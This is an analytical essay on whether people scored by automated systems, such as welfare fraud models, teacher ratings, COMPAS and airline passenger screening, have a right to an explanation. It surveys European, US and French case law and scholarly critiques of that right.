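In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the court found a violation of Article 8 in a case about Hungary's law on "integrity tests", in which undercover officers stage a situation, such as the offer of a bribe, to see how a public employee reacts. A trauma surgeon, an education expert, an adoption counselor and a child protection guardian complained that the law now covered people like them. The government had to tell employees within 15 working days that a test had ended, but the headnote lists among the law's faults that employees had no access to information about the test and no independent body to complain to. Hungary also had to destroy most of the material within 30 days unless it pointed to a crime, so the notice gave the employee very little to contest.

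Two weeks later the court ruled unanimously against Bulgaria, whose law allowed the secret services to place undercover agents in organizations and liberal professions. Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, identifies the fault as the lack of any effective guarantees against arbitrary action. The court again examined the law in the abstract, because the law's mere existence interfered with the complaining association's rights.

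### Whether notice defeats the purpose

Telling a suspect that his phone is being tapped makes the tap useless. This is a decisive objection to notice during an operation, which the Strasbourg court has never required, but a much weaker objection to notice afterwards. Some operations do stay sensitive for decades, but a service that decides for itself when disclosure has become harmless has little reason ever to decide that it has. Germany addresses this problem at least in part by giving the decision to an independent commission.

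The other reply is that independent overseers can protect people who never learn anything about their surveillance, but how well they do so varies. Polish courts approve as many as 99 percent of wiretap requests, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, an article on the Polish case by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. That figure is hard to interpret alone, since police who expect scrutiny may bring only strong cases. But UODO, Poland's data protection authority, objects that the courts give no reasons when they approve a request, so nobody can tell whether they considered it carefully.

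Official oversight can miss unjustified decisions, as Torsten Leander's case shows. Leander lost a temporary job at a Swedish naval museum in 1979 after a security check, and the government refused to tell him what was in his secret police file. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the Strasbourg court found no violation of Article 8, largely because members of parliament, an ombudsman and other officials supervised the system. Ten years later the Swedish government opened the file, which held details of his political and union activities. The government conceded that there had been no grounds for treating him as a security risk and paid him compensation.

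Even a diligent overseer would probably miss some errors about a person's life. An inspector who examined Marta's file would see that the register lists her brother at her address, and that the system had correctly counted him. Only Marta and her brother know that he moved out. Oversight can establish whether an agency followed its rules, but asking Marta is a better way to find this kind of mistake.

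The objection is also weaker for a benefits agency than for an intelligence service. Claimants know that the agency checks them, and a fraud score still works if they know it exists. An indicator might stop working once fraudsters know that, for example, a sudden deposit attracts attention. That is a reason to keep some details of the model secret, as the Dutch government did, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that the agency scored someone, which the government also did.

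### SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch system mentioned earlier, grew out of older projects that matched government files. In one of them, which began in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared water consumption with the living arrangements that welfare recipients had declared. Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis in 2014. The fullest account of how it worked comes from the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020):

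1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs for a project. They had to say which data, indicators and risk model they wanted to use.
2. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The foundation ran the coded records through the model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and unusual indicators added more. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit.
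4. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the labor inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the bodies that had asked for the project.

A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could obtain it on request. The permitted data included tax, debts, property, education, pensions and whether a person had met their civic integration duties. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

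The government published the start of each project in its official gazette but kept secret the indicators, the points, the cut-off and the data it had actually used. People could ask to see their entry in the register, but no law required anyone to tell them they had one, so they would first have had to suspect that it existed.

In court, the government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and looked for discrepancies. The campaign groups that had sued called it a dragnet that used self-learning software. The judges could not tell who was right, because the government had refused to show them the model. They accepted for the sake of argument that SyRI did not yet use machine learning, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it.

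The government said it kept the information secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. This seems at odds with a requirement the judges cited from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, that a law interfering with private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The judges left open whether the legislation met this requirement because they thought it failed on other grounds.

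The government put welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the judges agreed that fighting it was a pressing social need. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the ruling somewhat disappointing. The judges also thought that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. The government could not show that this interference was proportionate, mainly because of its secrecy.

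Because of the secrecy around SyRI, people with a risk report could not defend themselves, and people without one could not know whether the government had processed their data on proper grounds. The judges held that people without a report must also reasonably be able to follow what happens to their data. The secrecy also prevented anyone from ruling out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, but they could not determine whether it did.

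The judges objected to SyRI's secrecy and also to the lack of independent review before a project began, even though a project could combine so many kinds of data. Each participating agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and the group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters.

The claimants won, and Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that the judgment is final because the government did not appeal. But the judgment gives less support to a right to explanation than its reputation suggests. The judges wrote that the legislation provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to compensate, so a government might be able to keep its model secret if it had strong enough independent review. The judges also refused the claimants' request for an order to disclose the risk models from two projects. They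 pointed to a separate procedure in the administrative courts and said that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to hand over the models.

### Conclusions as a separate intrusion

The Dutch judges dealt mainly with how the state used its data. Three years later, the German constitutional court looked more closely at what police can infer by computer from data they already hold. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had authorized their police to combine separate databases and search them for signs of future crime. Hamburg had not yet used this power, but police in Hesse ran such searches thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA. The databases contained information about victims, witnesses and anyone whose phone had connected to a particular mast at a particular time, as well as suspects.

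The court held that analysing data the police had already collected needs a justification of its own. According to its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the new knowledge that software extracts from such data can intrude on a person more than the original collection did. For Marta, this would mean that her agency has to justify the score as well as its access to her bank account.

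In its judgment, the court treated opacity as making the intrusion worse. If nobody can retrace how software linked a person to a crime, neither that person nor an overseer can find and correct errors. The court was especially wary of self-learning systems because they can develop in ways their programmers no longer follow. Police may use such systems only under special procedural safeguards. A legislature that wants to let police search before there is any identifiable danger must explicitly exclude them.

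The court then faced the difficulty that had troubled the judges in Strasbourg. People whose data the police analyze usually never find out, so they don't sue, and administrative courts can't refine the rules case by case. To compensate, the legislature must require the authorities to set out in general terms, document and publish the criteria they use. Officers must also record in writing why they analyzed particular data, so that data protection officers can check their reasons. The public would therefore get an explanation of the system and overseers would get reasons in individual cases, but the person concerned might get neither notice nor reasons.

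The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using a restricted version of its own provision until the end of September 2023. GFF, a German civil liberties group, says that newer laws in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere still fall short, and has since filed further complaints. In March 2026 the hacker association Chaos Computer Club submitted an expert statement to the court on the reformed Hesse law (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*).

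### Whether a conclusion is personal data

A person can ask to see her personal data, so it matters whether a conclusion about her counts as personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has given two answers that are hard to reconcile.

In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to read the internal memos in which case officers recorded facts about them, such as name, nationality and religion, and analyzed how the law applied to them. The court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access lets people check whether data about them are correct and lawfully processed. An applicant can check his date of birth, but he cannot correct a legal analysis in the same way. Giving him the analysis would instead serve the purpose of access to official documents.

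Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an examination and wanted to see his script. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It said that personal data include opinions and assessments if they relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments did, since they expressed a view of Nowak's performance and could affect his career. The ruling did not allow him to improve his answers afterwards, because they accurately recorded what he had known on the day.

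A fraud score looks much more like an examiner's comment than legal analysis. It is an assessment of Marta, it was made to evaluate her, and it cost her the rent. Under the reasoning in *Nowak*, it should be personal data, and so should a caseworker's note that she may be hiding assets. If the caseworker also wrote that insurance money counts as savings under benefits law, *YS* suggests that she has no right to read that part as personal data. EU law also contains a separate right to information about some automated decisions, which dates back to a 1995 directive and is now part of the GDPR. That right may entitle her to more information.

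### Where privacy stops

The right to have inaccurate data corrected is hard to apply to a score. Marta can show that her brother's address is wrong by producing his new lease, but there is no comparable fact against which to check her score of 0.81. The score could be the correct output of the model and still give a false picture of her. To address this, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would require organizations to justify such conclusions as well as disclose them.

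Even without a new right, privacy can entitle Marta to somewhat more than the score itself. She cannot check whether the agency processed her data lawfully unless she knows which data went into the score, so she has a good claim to learn that the system used her bank balance and the register entry. The Dutch judgment and the 2023 German judgment also support publishing the system's criteria, though mainly to allow oversight of the state, and both courts left room for keeping details secret.

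The argument is weaker at the next step, where Marta asks how much each fact contributed to her score and why the agency thought this was enough to stop her payments. These questions concern how an official used power over her, and privacy bears on them only indirectly. Suppose her brother did live with her, the €9,000 was hidden savings, and the agency had collected and combined all of this information lawfully. She could learn everything privacy entitles her to know and find nothing to correct, and she might still want to ask why the agency stopped her rent money before hearing from her.

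## The argument from fair procedure

Marta can write back to her benefits agency, but she can't tell from its one-sentence letter what to write. Her brother's new lease would answer one of the agency's suspicions and the insurer's settlement letter would answer the other, but she has no reason to send either because she doesn't know what the agency suspects. According to the argument from fair procedure, whoever has the power to take something important from a person must hear them, and the person can't make use of a hearing without knowing which reasons they have to answer. On this view, the agency has given Marta no real chance to respond.

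Courts accepted this long before agencies used software to score people. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before officials stop a person's welfare payments, they must explain why and give the person a hearing. But the right is flexible. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the same court let officials stop a man's disability benefits after an exchange of documents and hold a full hearing only afterwards. American judges weigh the cost to the government of another safeguard against what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, and how much the safeguard would reduce that risk.

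A hearing prevents mistakes and shows people that the government has dealt with them fairly. These purposes can conflict. If Marta's agency had a model that was almost never wrong, hearings would correct few mistakes, and someone who cared only about accuracy might rather spend the money on better data. Someone who thinks the agency owes claimants a hearing out of respect would still insist on a hearing and on the reasons for the decision.

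### What the treaties promise

| Provision | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 2(3) | An effective remedy for violations of Covenant rights |
| Covenant, Article 14 | A fair hearing before an independent tribunal, on criminal charges and in lawsuits about rights and obligations |
| European Convention, Article 6 | A fair hearing before an independent tribunal, on criminal charges and on civil rights and obligations |
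| European Convention, Article 13 | An effective remedy before a national authority for violations of Convention rights |
| EU Charter, Article 41 | A chance to be heard before an adverse decision, access to one's file, and reasons for the decision |
| EU Charter, Article 47 | An effective remedy and a fair hearing before a tribunal for violations of rights under EU law |

Article 41 comes closest to what Marta needs, but it binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and her agency belongs to a member state. When national officials apply EU law, the EU's Court of Justice holds them to similar duties under unwritten general principles. Article 47 also binds member states when they apply EU law, so it is more useful to most people.

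Article 6 helps Marta because the European Court of Human Rights generally treats disputes over welfare benefits as disputes about civil rights. But the article governs the court that hears her appeal and doesn't require the benefits agency to behave like a court. Article 13 applies only if she has an arguable complaint under another article of the Convention, such as Article 8 on private life. Judges therefore have to decide whether a hearing or a remedy is of any use to someone who cannot find out how a system scored them.

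### When the score is the whole case

Public school teachers in Houston, Texas, brought this question to court in 2014. The school district had begun rating them with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test results among a teacher's students with the state average. The district divided the difference by its standard error and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five bands. A teacher who scored −1.99 was rated "below" average and one who scored −2.01 "well below", although the difference between those scores was not statistically meaningful.

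In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, it reported removing 20 to 25 percent of them.

SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them from the teachers and from the district, which never checked the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of their students. The district admitted that no teacher could recalculate a score from this, and the teachers' expert could not do so even with much more access. A mistake in one teacher's data could also affect colleagues' scores, because correcting one score might change all the others. The district told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis for one person, partly because it would have to pay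 for it again.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) applied the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under earlier rulings, a public school had to tell a teacher the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The judge also relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston judge thought the teachers were in the same position, because they had only what this report calls a system-level explanation.

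The district objected that the teachers could not put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that the district would then have to give up its policy of dismissing teachers on the basis of those secrets.

The ruling is narrow. The teachers had a claim only because their contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, and the judge was concerned with whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The teachers also argued that EVAAS was an irrational way to measure teaching, but they lost that claim because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. A teacher could therefore have checked every number and still lost her job because of a formula she thought irrational.

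The judge had only refused to throw out the due process claim before trial. No trial followed, and the teachers never learned how SAS had scored them. Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

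### When the score is one factor among several

Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument in Wisconsin a year earlier. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from Northpointe's COMPAS program, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation.

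Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed its factors, so the parties could not even agree on how the program used Loomis's sex. Loomis thought it treated being a man as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a July 2016 judgment reproduced by FindLaw, the state's supreme court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of his previous arrests. He had seen the same report as the judge and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

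The court did restrict future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not settle whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn them about several things:

- Northpointe keeps the weighing of factors secret.
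- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also writing separately, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers, and that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

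Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The 21 answers seem a poor substitute for what Loomis asked for. Even if they were all accurate, he could not use them to show that COMPAS gave his arrests too much weight. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help a defendant challenge a score. In the court's favor, Loomis's lawyer accepted that the sentence could not have been challenged if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. If the scores made no difference to the sentence, explaining them would not have helped Loomis.

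The Houston judge cited *Loomis* as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome. Houston's school district had also called its score just one factor that a hearing officer might consider, but the judge replied that, given the district's targets, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard it. So the two rulings are compatible in principle. A person must be able to test the evidence that decides their case, but has a weaker claim to test evidence that only supports the decision. But it is hard to tell which role a score played. Marta's caseworker may sincerely say that he looked at her whole file, but he opened it because of her 0.81 score.

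### Systems that officials themselves cannot explain

Houston's school district might have found a supplier willing to reveal its formula, but officials using a system that keeps changing its own rules may be unable to explain a result even if nobody is hiding anything from them.

French senators raised this problem in 2018, when parliament passed a law allowing public authorities to take some decisions about individuals on the basis of an algorithm alone. The senators challenged the law before it came into force, so there was no claimant and no authority had yet withheld anything. They argued that a self-learning system could revise its rules until the authority no longer knew which ones it was applying. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law on this point, but read strict conditions into it:

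- The authority must say in its decision that it used an algorithm, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. The person can also go to court, and the judge can demand information about the algorithm.
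- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, for example about health, religion or ethnic origin.
- The authority must understand and control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the system to them. It may not rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The last condition amounts to a right to an individual explanation, which neither American court recognised. But these conditions apply only when the authority relies on the algorithm alone, so it can avoid them by involving an official. A report published by Vie publique, a French government information service, notes that courts and academics have questioned how much officials contribute to decisions that authorities call "partly automated". It also mentions complaints about Affelnet, the procedure that assigns pupils to upper secondary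 schools.

The EU's Court of Justice considered self-learning systems in a case about air travel. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares passengers with police databases and with a set of criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. Passengers do not learn the criteria. A Belgian human rights organization, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive before the Belgian Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice for guidance. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

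The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. They added that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. That could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy under Article 47, especially if they suspected discrimination.

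The judges also held that the authorities need not show a passenger the criteria while handling the case. But the authorities must ensure that the passenger understands how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

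An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) finds many standards for future security laws in this judgment. However, the court's ban on self-learning systems depends on one word in a directive about air travel, and it covers only systems that can change themselves without human review. A welfare-fraud model trained once on past cases and never altered could be just as opaque, so the court's point about effective remedies should apply to it, but the court did not have to decide that.

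### Asking for information as a citizen

A journalist or campaign group that Marta's agency has never scored might still want to know how the agency scores people. Freedom of expression might help them, though the right to a hearing does not. Article 10 of the European Convention protects the freedom to receive information but, unlike the corresponding article of the Covenant, does not mention seeking it. The Strasbourg court was slow to find in Article 10 any right to documents held by the state.

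Mazur's *Right to Access Information as a Collective-Based Approach* traces the change to 2006, when a Czech environmental group asked for documents about a nuclear power station. The group lost because the court thought the information was essentially technical and not a matter of public interest, but the court accepted that Article 10 could apply to such requests. Ten years later, in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary*, the court ruled in favor of a group that wanted police records on the appointment of public defenders. The court still recognized no general right to official information. It considers why the applicant wants the information, whether the public has an interest in it, whether the applicant acts as a public watchdog, and whether the information is ready and available.

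Mazur prefers this approach because discrimination by an automated system usually affects a group, while the GDPR gives rights mainly to individuals. A campaign group that obtained a system's factors and their weights could check, for example, whether the system disadvantaged citizens of other EU countries, which no single claimant could see from her own score. The approach suits someone like the claimant who scored 0.12, who has nothing to appeal against. It is less useful to Marta, who wants to know about her own case. An agency also would not have to produce an explanation that it did not already have, and it might argue, as in the Czech case, that the details of its model are merely technical.

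France has gone further under its own constitution. A students' union, UNEF, wanted to know which algorithms universities used to sort applications, but the law gave only applicants a right to ask, and only about their own cases. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses the resulting decision, in which the council recognized a constitutional right of access to administrative documents and required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used algorithms.

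### Banks, employers and platforms

The Houston teachers could sue because a public body employed them. The Fourteenth Amendment would have given them no claim against a private school that used the same program. Even a claim against the state requires that people stand to lose something they already have. In a Tennessee case that the Houston judge discussed, teachers who missed out on performance bonuses had no protected interest in them. Most people whom a bank or an employer turns down are in a similar position, because they are asking for something they never had.

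Some people think the argument should apply only to public officials, who have to justify what they do because they act in everyone's name and use powers that nobody can opt out of. A homeowner who chooses one builder over another doesn't owe the other an explanation, and a bank is likewise choosing whom to trust with its own money. The rejected borrower can try another bank. If she sues, Article 6 guarantees her a fair hearing in court, but it doesn't create a right to a loan.

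Others reply that an organization's power over people matters, regardless of who owns it. Trying another bank is pointless if every bank buys scores from the same credit bureau. A driver may be just as stuck when a platform that provides most of her income closes her account. This is close to Vredenburgh's view that a private institution can be as unavoidable as a tax office.

As a moral argument, this seems right for credit bureaus and large platforms, but hardly for the homeowner. It is harder to turn into law. States have a duty to protect people from companies, and this may oblige them to legislate. When people already have a legal right against a company, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, a remedy may be worthless to them without information about the decision.

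The Court of Justice accepted only part of this second point in *Meister* (2012). A German company had twice rejected Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, without an interview, and she asked for information about the person it had hired. The court held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. To get an explanation from a company, people generally have to rely on a statute, as the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025) relied on the GDPR.

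### An explanation, or a new decision

Suppose a second caseworker ignores Marta's score, reads her bank statements and the insurer's letter, and writes that benefits law disregards insurance payments of this kind. Marta gets her money and a decision she can understand. She no longer needs to know how the system calculated her score of 0.81, and it is hard to see what else fair procedure could require for her.

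Much of the case law points in this direction. French authorities may not rely on the algorithm alone when deciding appeals, and Wisconsin's judges must give independent reasons for a sentence. In the air travel case, the Court of Justice told authorities to prefer the human reviewer's conclusion where it differed from the program's. Biltgen (2024), one of the judges in the air travel case, cited a much older ruling, *Commission v Spain* (2006), in a speech on automated decisions. Spain had refused to admit two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens because a shared European database listed them as people to turn away. The court held that Spain should first have checked whether each man was a genuine threat.

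This solution works only if the new decision is independent. Houston's teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, but if the teachers were right, the ratings merely repeated the scores. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.81 without knowing what produced it also has no good way to tell how far to discount it. The Court of Justice noted that passenger screening produced many false matches, and it required states to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for checking them.

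Sometimes a score is the only evidence for a decision. If nothing but a low score suggests that someone teaches badly, a new decision-maker who ignores it has no case against the teacher. Fair procedure then requires the authority either to let the person test the score or to drop it and decide on evidence the person can answer. This is weaker than a right to an explanation in every case, since the authority may choose the second option. But it prevents an agency from taking away someone's income because of a score it can't or won't explain.

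A new decision cannot resolve a complaint about how a person was selected for review. Suppose Marta's savings are over the limit and a careful caseworker rightly stops her payments. The system might still have selected her because it gives higher scores to people with foreign surnames, while claimants with the same savings and different names go unchecked. The decision about her savings would not reveal this. To find out, Marta or a court hearing her case would need to see the selection criteria, as the Court of Justice required for air passengers.

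## The argument that explanation is the wrong demand

Suppose Marta received everything that the arguments from agency, privacy and fair procedure support: notice, a description of the fraud model, the data behind her score and an honest account of how those data produced 0.81. She could still be without her rent money. Critics of the right to explanation start from this possibility. Most of them want people like Marta to have more protection and think the effort spent on explanations would do more good elsewhere, though they disagree about where.

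### A loan refused at 55

Górski's examples from credit scoring, taken together, describe a 55-year-old man whose bank refuses him a loan. Software for explaining models can produce several kinds of statement about the refusal. A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down, might show that his age contributed 40 percent towards the rejection. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the data that would have produced a different result, might be that the bank would have approved the loan had he been 50 or younger. Because he can't change his age, another tool might look for a change he can make, such as cancelling his credit cards.

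Even if all of these statements were accurate, he still wouldn't know whether the bank was entitled to hold his age against him. They can also confuse him, because a model may give income half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides his case. Górski thinks such output suits developers debugging models but is alien to lawyers, who work with facts and chains of argument. A bank that gives it to customers complies with the law only in form, which the paper calls a "regulatory fiction".

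On this view the bank owes him a justification. It should set out the facts of his case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that leads from these to the refusal, in a form that he and a supervisory authority can both examine. The argument could draw on the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use no more of it than is necessary and proportionate for the loan. The bank might argue that a 20-year loan would run until he was 75 and that his pension would not cover the repayments. He could answer with a pension statement. A bank that had only a statistical link between age and default would find it much harder to justify the refusal.

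Górski compares the scoring system to an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge cannot justify a ruling just by writing that an expert has decided the case. A bank that buys a score from an agency should likewise have to give its own reasons.

This is convincing about what the customer should receive, but he also needs some assurance that the bank's justification is the real reason for the refusal. Suppose the system rejected him because of his age, and an employee then wrote a sound paragraph about his pension. Sometimes the mismatch wouldn't matter. If Marta's savings are over the legal limit, for example, it makes no difference why the agency checked them. But lenders and employers have discretion, and the law forbids them to use it on certain grounds. Whether the bank discriminated depends at least partly on what caused the refusal, and a well-written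 justification can conceal that.

Górski allows for this point, mentioning that someone who learns from an explanation that a model discriminates by age can use this in court. Górski also suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Even then, the justification depends on someone being able to see how the system reached its result. A defender of explanation can accept that the bank must meet Górski's standard and add that someone, not necessarily the customer, must be able to compare the bank's stated reasons with what its system did.

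### Better decisions in place of better explanations

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object that the right leaves the work to the person least able to do it. A claimant has to suspect that something is wrong, request an explanation, understand it and then challenge the decision, often without legal aid. Europeans could already ask organizations for copies of their personal data, but Edwards and Veale report that those who did so effectively were mainly journalists and insiders who knew how a company organized its files. They expect even fewer people to ask for explanations. Their 2017 paper, *Slave to the Algorithm*, had already concluded that the right was unlikely to be a complete remedy.

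The explanation also covers only one person, whereas bias, such as higher scores for people with foreign surnames, may be visible only when the results for everyone are compared. The early victims would have lost their money long before anyone noticed the bias.

Edwards and Veale worry most that a right people can hardly use will persuade everyone that the problem is solved. They call this the "transparency fallacy" and compare it to online consent, which once protected privacy but became a formality as people agreed to policies they had not read and could not negotiate.

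Edwards and Veale would rather catch bad systems early. The GDPR requires organizations to do an impact assessment before processing data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, and to consult the regulator if the risk would remain high. Draft guidance from EU regulators listed ten warning signs and called for an assessment if any two were present. Marta's agency would show at least three, because it scores people, combines datasets and deals with vulnerable people. For systems already in use, Edwards and Veale want campaign groups to be able to bring complaints without first finding a victim. They also propose depositories where outsiders could examine models and data, like the secure rooms where statistics offices let researchers study sensitive records.

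Edwards and Veale acknowledge the weaknesses of these alternatives. Regulators lack staff and technical skill. Private certification schemes depend on their members' fees, so they have little reason to punish members, and the American privacy seal TRUSTe had a long record of overlooking serious breaches. They also concede that impact assessments do not replace explanations, since organizations write them for system builders and regulators and need not publish them.

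Their concession that campaign groups would find it hard to act as watchdogs without access to training data, outputs and models helps the defenders more. Courts have been reluctant to order such access. In a 1993 Scottish dispute over compensation for land, a tribunal doubted a rent figure because nobody had shown how a computer system calculated it, but it simply disregarded the figure and showed no interest in finding out more. Collective oversight therefore takes the burden off Marta, but the overseers need to understand the system in more detail than she would.

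Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would go further and judge automated systems by their outcomes. Taylor starts from the purposes that explanations are supposed to serve, such as checking that decisions are fair, letting people control their own lives and detecting harm to society. A mortgage applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a longer history of borrowing. To judge whether this is fair, she has to know why borrowing history counts. It may be good evidence that someone handles credit responsibly, or it may only be a sign of wealth, in which case the bank is entrenching inequality. But Taylor thinks that demanding a reason from the system is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you, because a system that found the correlation in its training data had no reason of its own for using it.

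Taylor considers it justified to act against a system that consistently favors the rich or damages people's chances of moving up in society, even if nobody knows how the system works. Taylor models this view on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what goes on in the misogynist's mind.

One of Taylor's own examples suggests that outcomes are not always enough to judge a decision by. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped final exams, automated calculations gave lower grades to British pupils from underperforming schools, which caused a public outcry. But pupils at those schools might have received lower grades in ordinary exams too. The results looked unjust largely because people knew the calculation used a school's expected performance, so a good pupil could lose marks for attending a bad school.

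Outcomes are also a poor guide to a single case. Suppose the agency stops payments to 1,000 people and 950 of them turn out to have hidden assets. Its record looks good, even though it wrongly stopped payments to the other 50, including Marta. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve each purpose of explanation, and it seems to serve them worst in cases of individual error.

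The comparison with the cloud also ignores the bank, whose staff chose to predict defaults, let the system use borrowing history and kept the system after seeing what it did. Taylor accepts that a system may in this sense reflect the reasons of the organization using it, but points out that organizations often hide those reasons too. Defenders would say that this is why people need a right to the reasons, which a bank, unlike a cloud, can give.

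### Controlling the conclusion itself

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, think that explanations come too late. An explanation follows the decision and doesn't ensure that the inference behind it was justified. The right they propose would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which include those that invade people's privacy or damage their reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Marta's score would belong to the second group, even though a caseworker took the final step.

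The duty would fall on the controller, which in the GDPR is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Before using such inferences on a large scale, the controller would have to show three things:

| What the controller must show | What this would mean for Marta's agency |
|---|---|
| The data are an acceptable basis for the inference | Explaining why it may use bank balances and the population register to look for fraud |
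| The inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose | Explaining why a suspicion of hidden assets should determine whose payments it reviews |
| The data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable | Showing how often the register is out of date and how often a sudden deposit has really meant hidden assets |

The controller would also have to disclose whether it relies on proxies for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and whether it uses surprising connections, such as one between creditworthiness and how a person clicks through a website. The controller should not be the only judge of whether an intrusion is proportionate. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a former German rule on credit scoring, in force from 2010, that required scientifically sound methods and relevant data. The rule also prohibited predictions based solely on a person's address and required lenders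 that used addresses at all to tell people.

People could then challenge the inference. A borrower could not disprove a forecast that she will default within five years, but she could supply missing information or argue that the data are irrelevant. The controller could still keep its conclusion, because Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want to take the decision away from private companies.

This argument is strong against anyone who relies on explanation alone. A challenge succeeds only if the decision-maker has broken some rule. If no rule limits what a lender may infer from clicks, a rejected borrower who receives a complete explanation learns how the lender judged her but has no grounds to challenge the decision.

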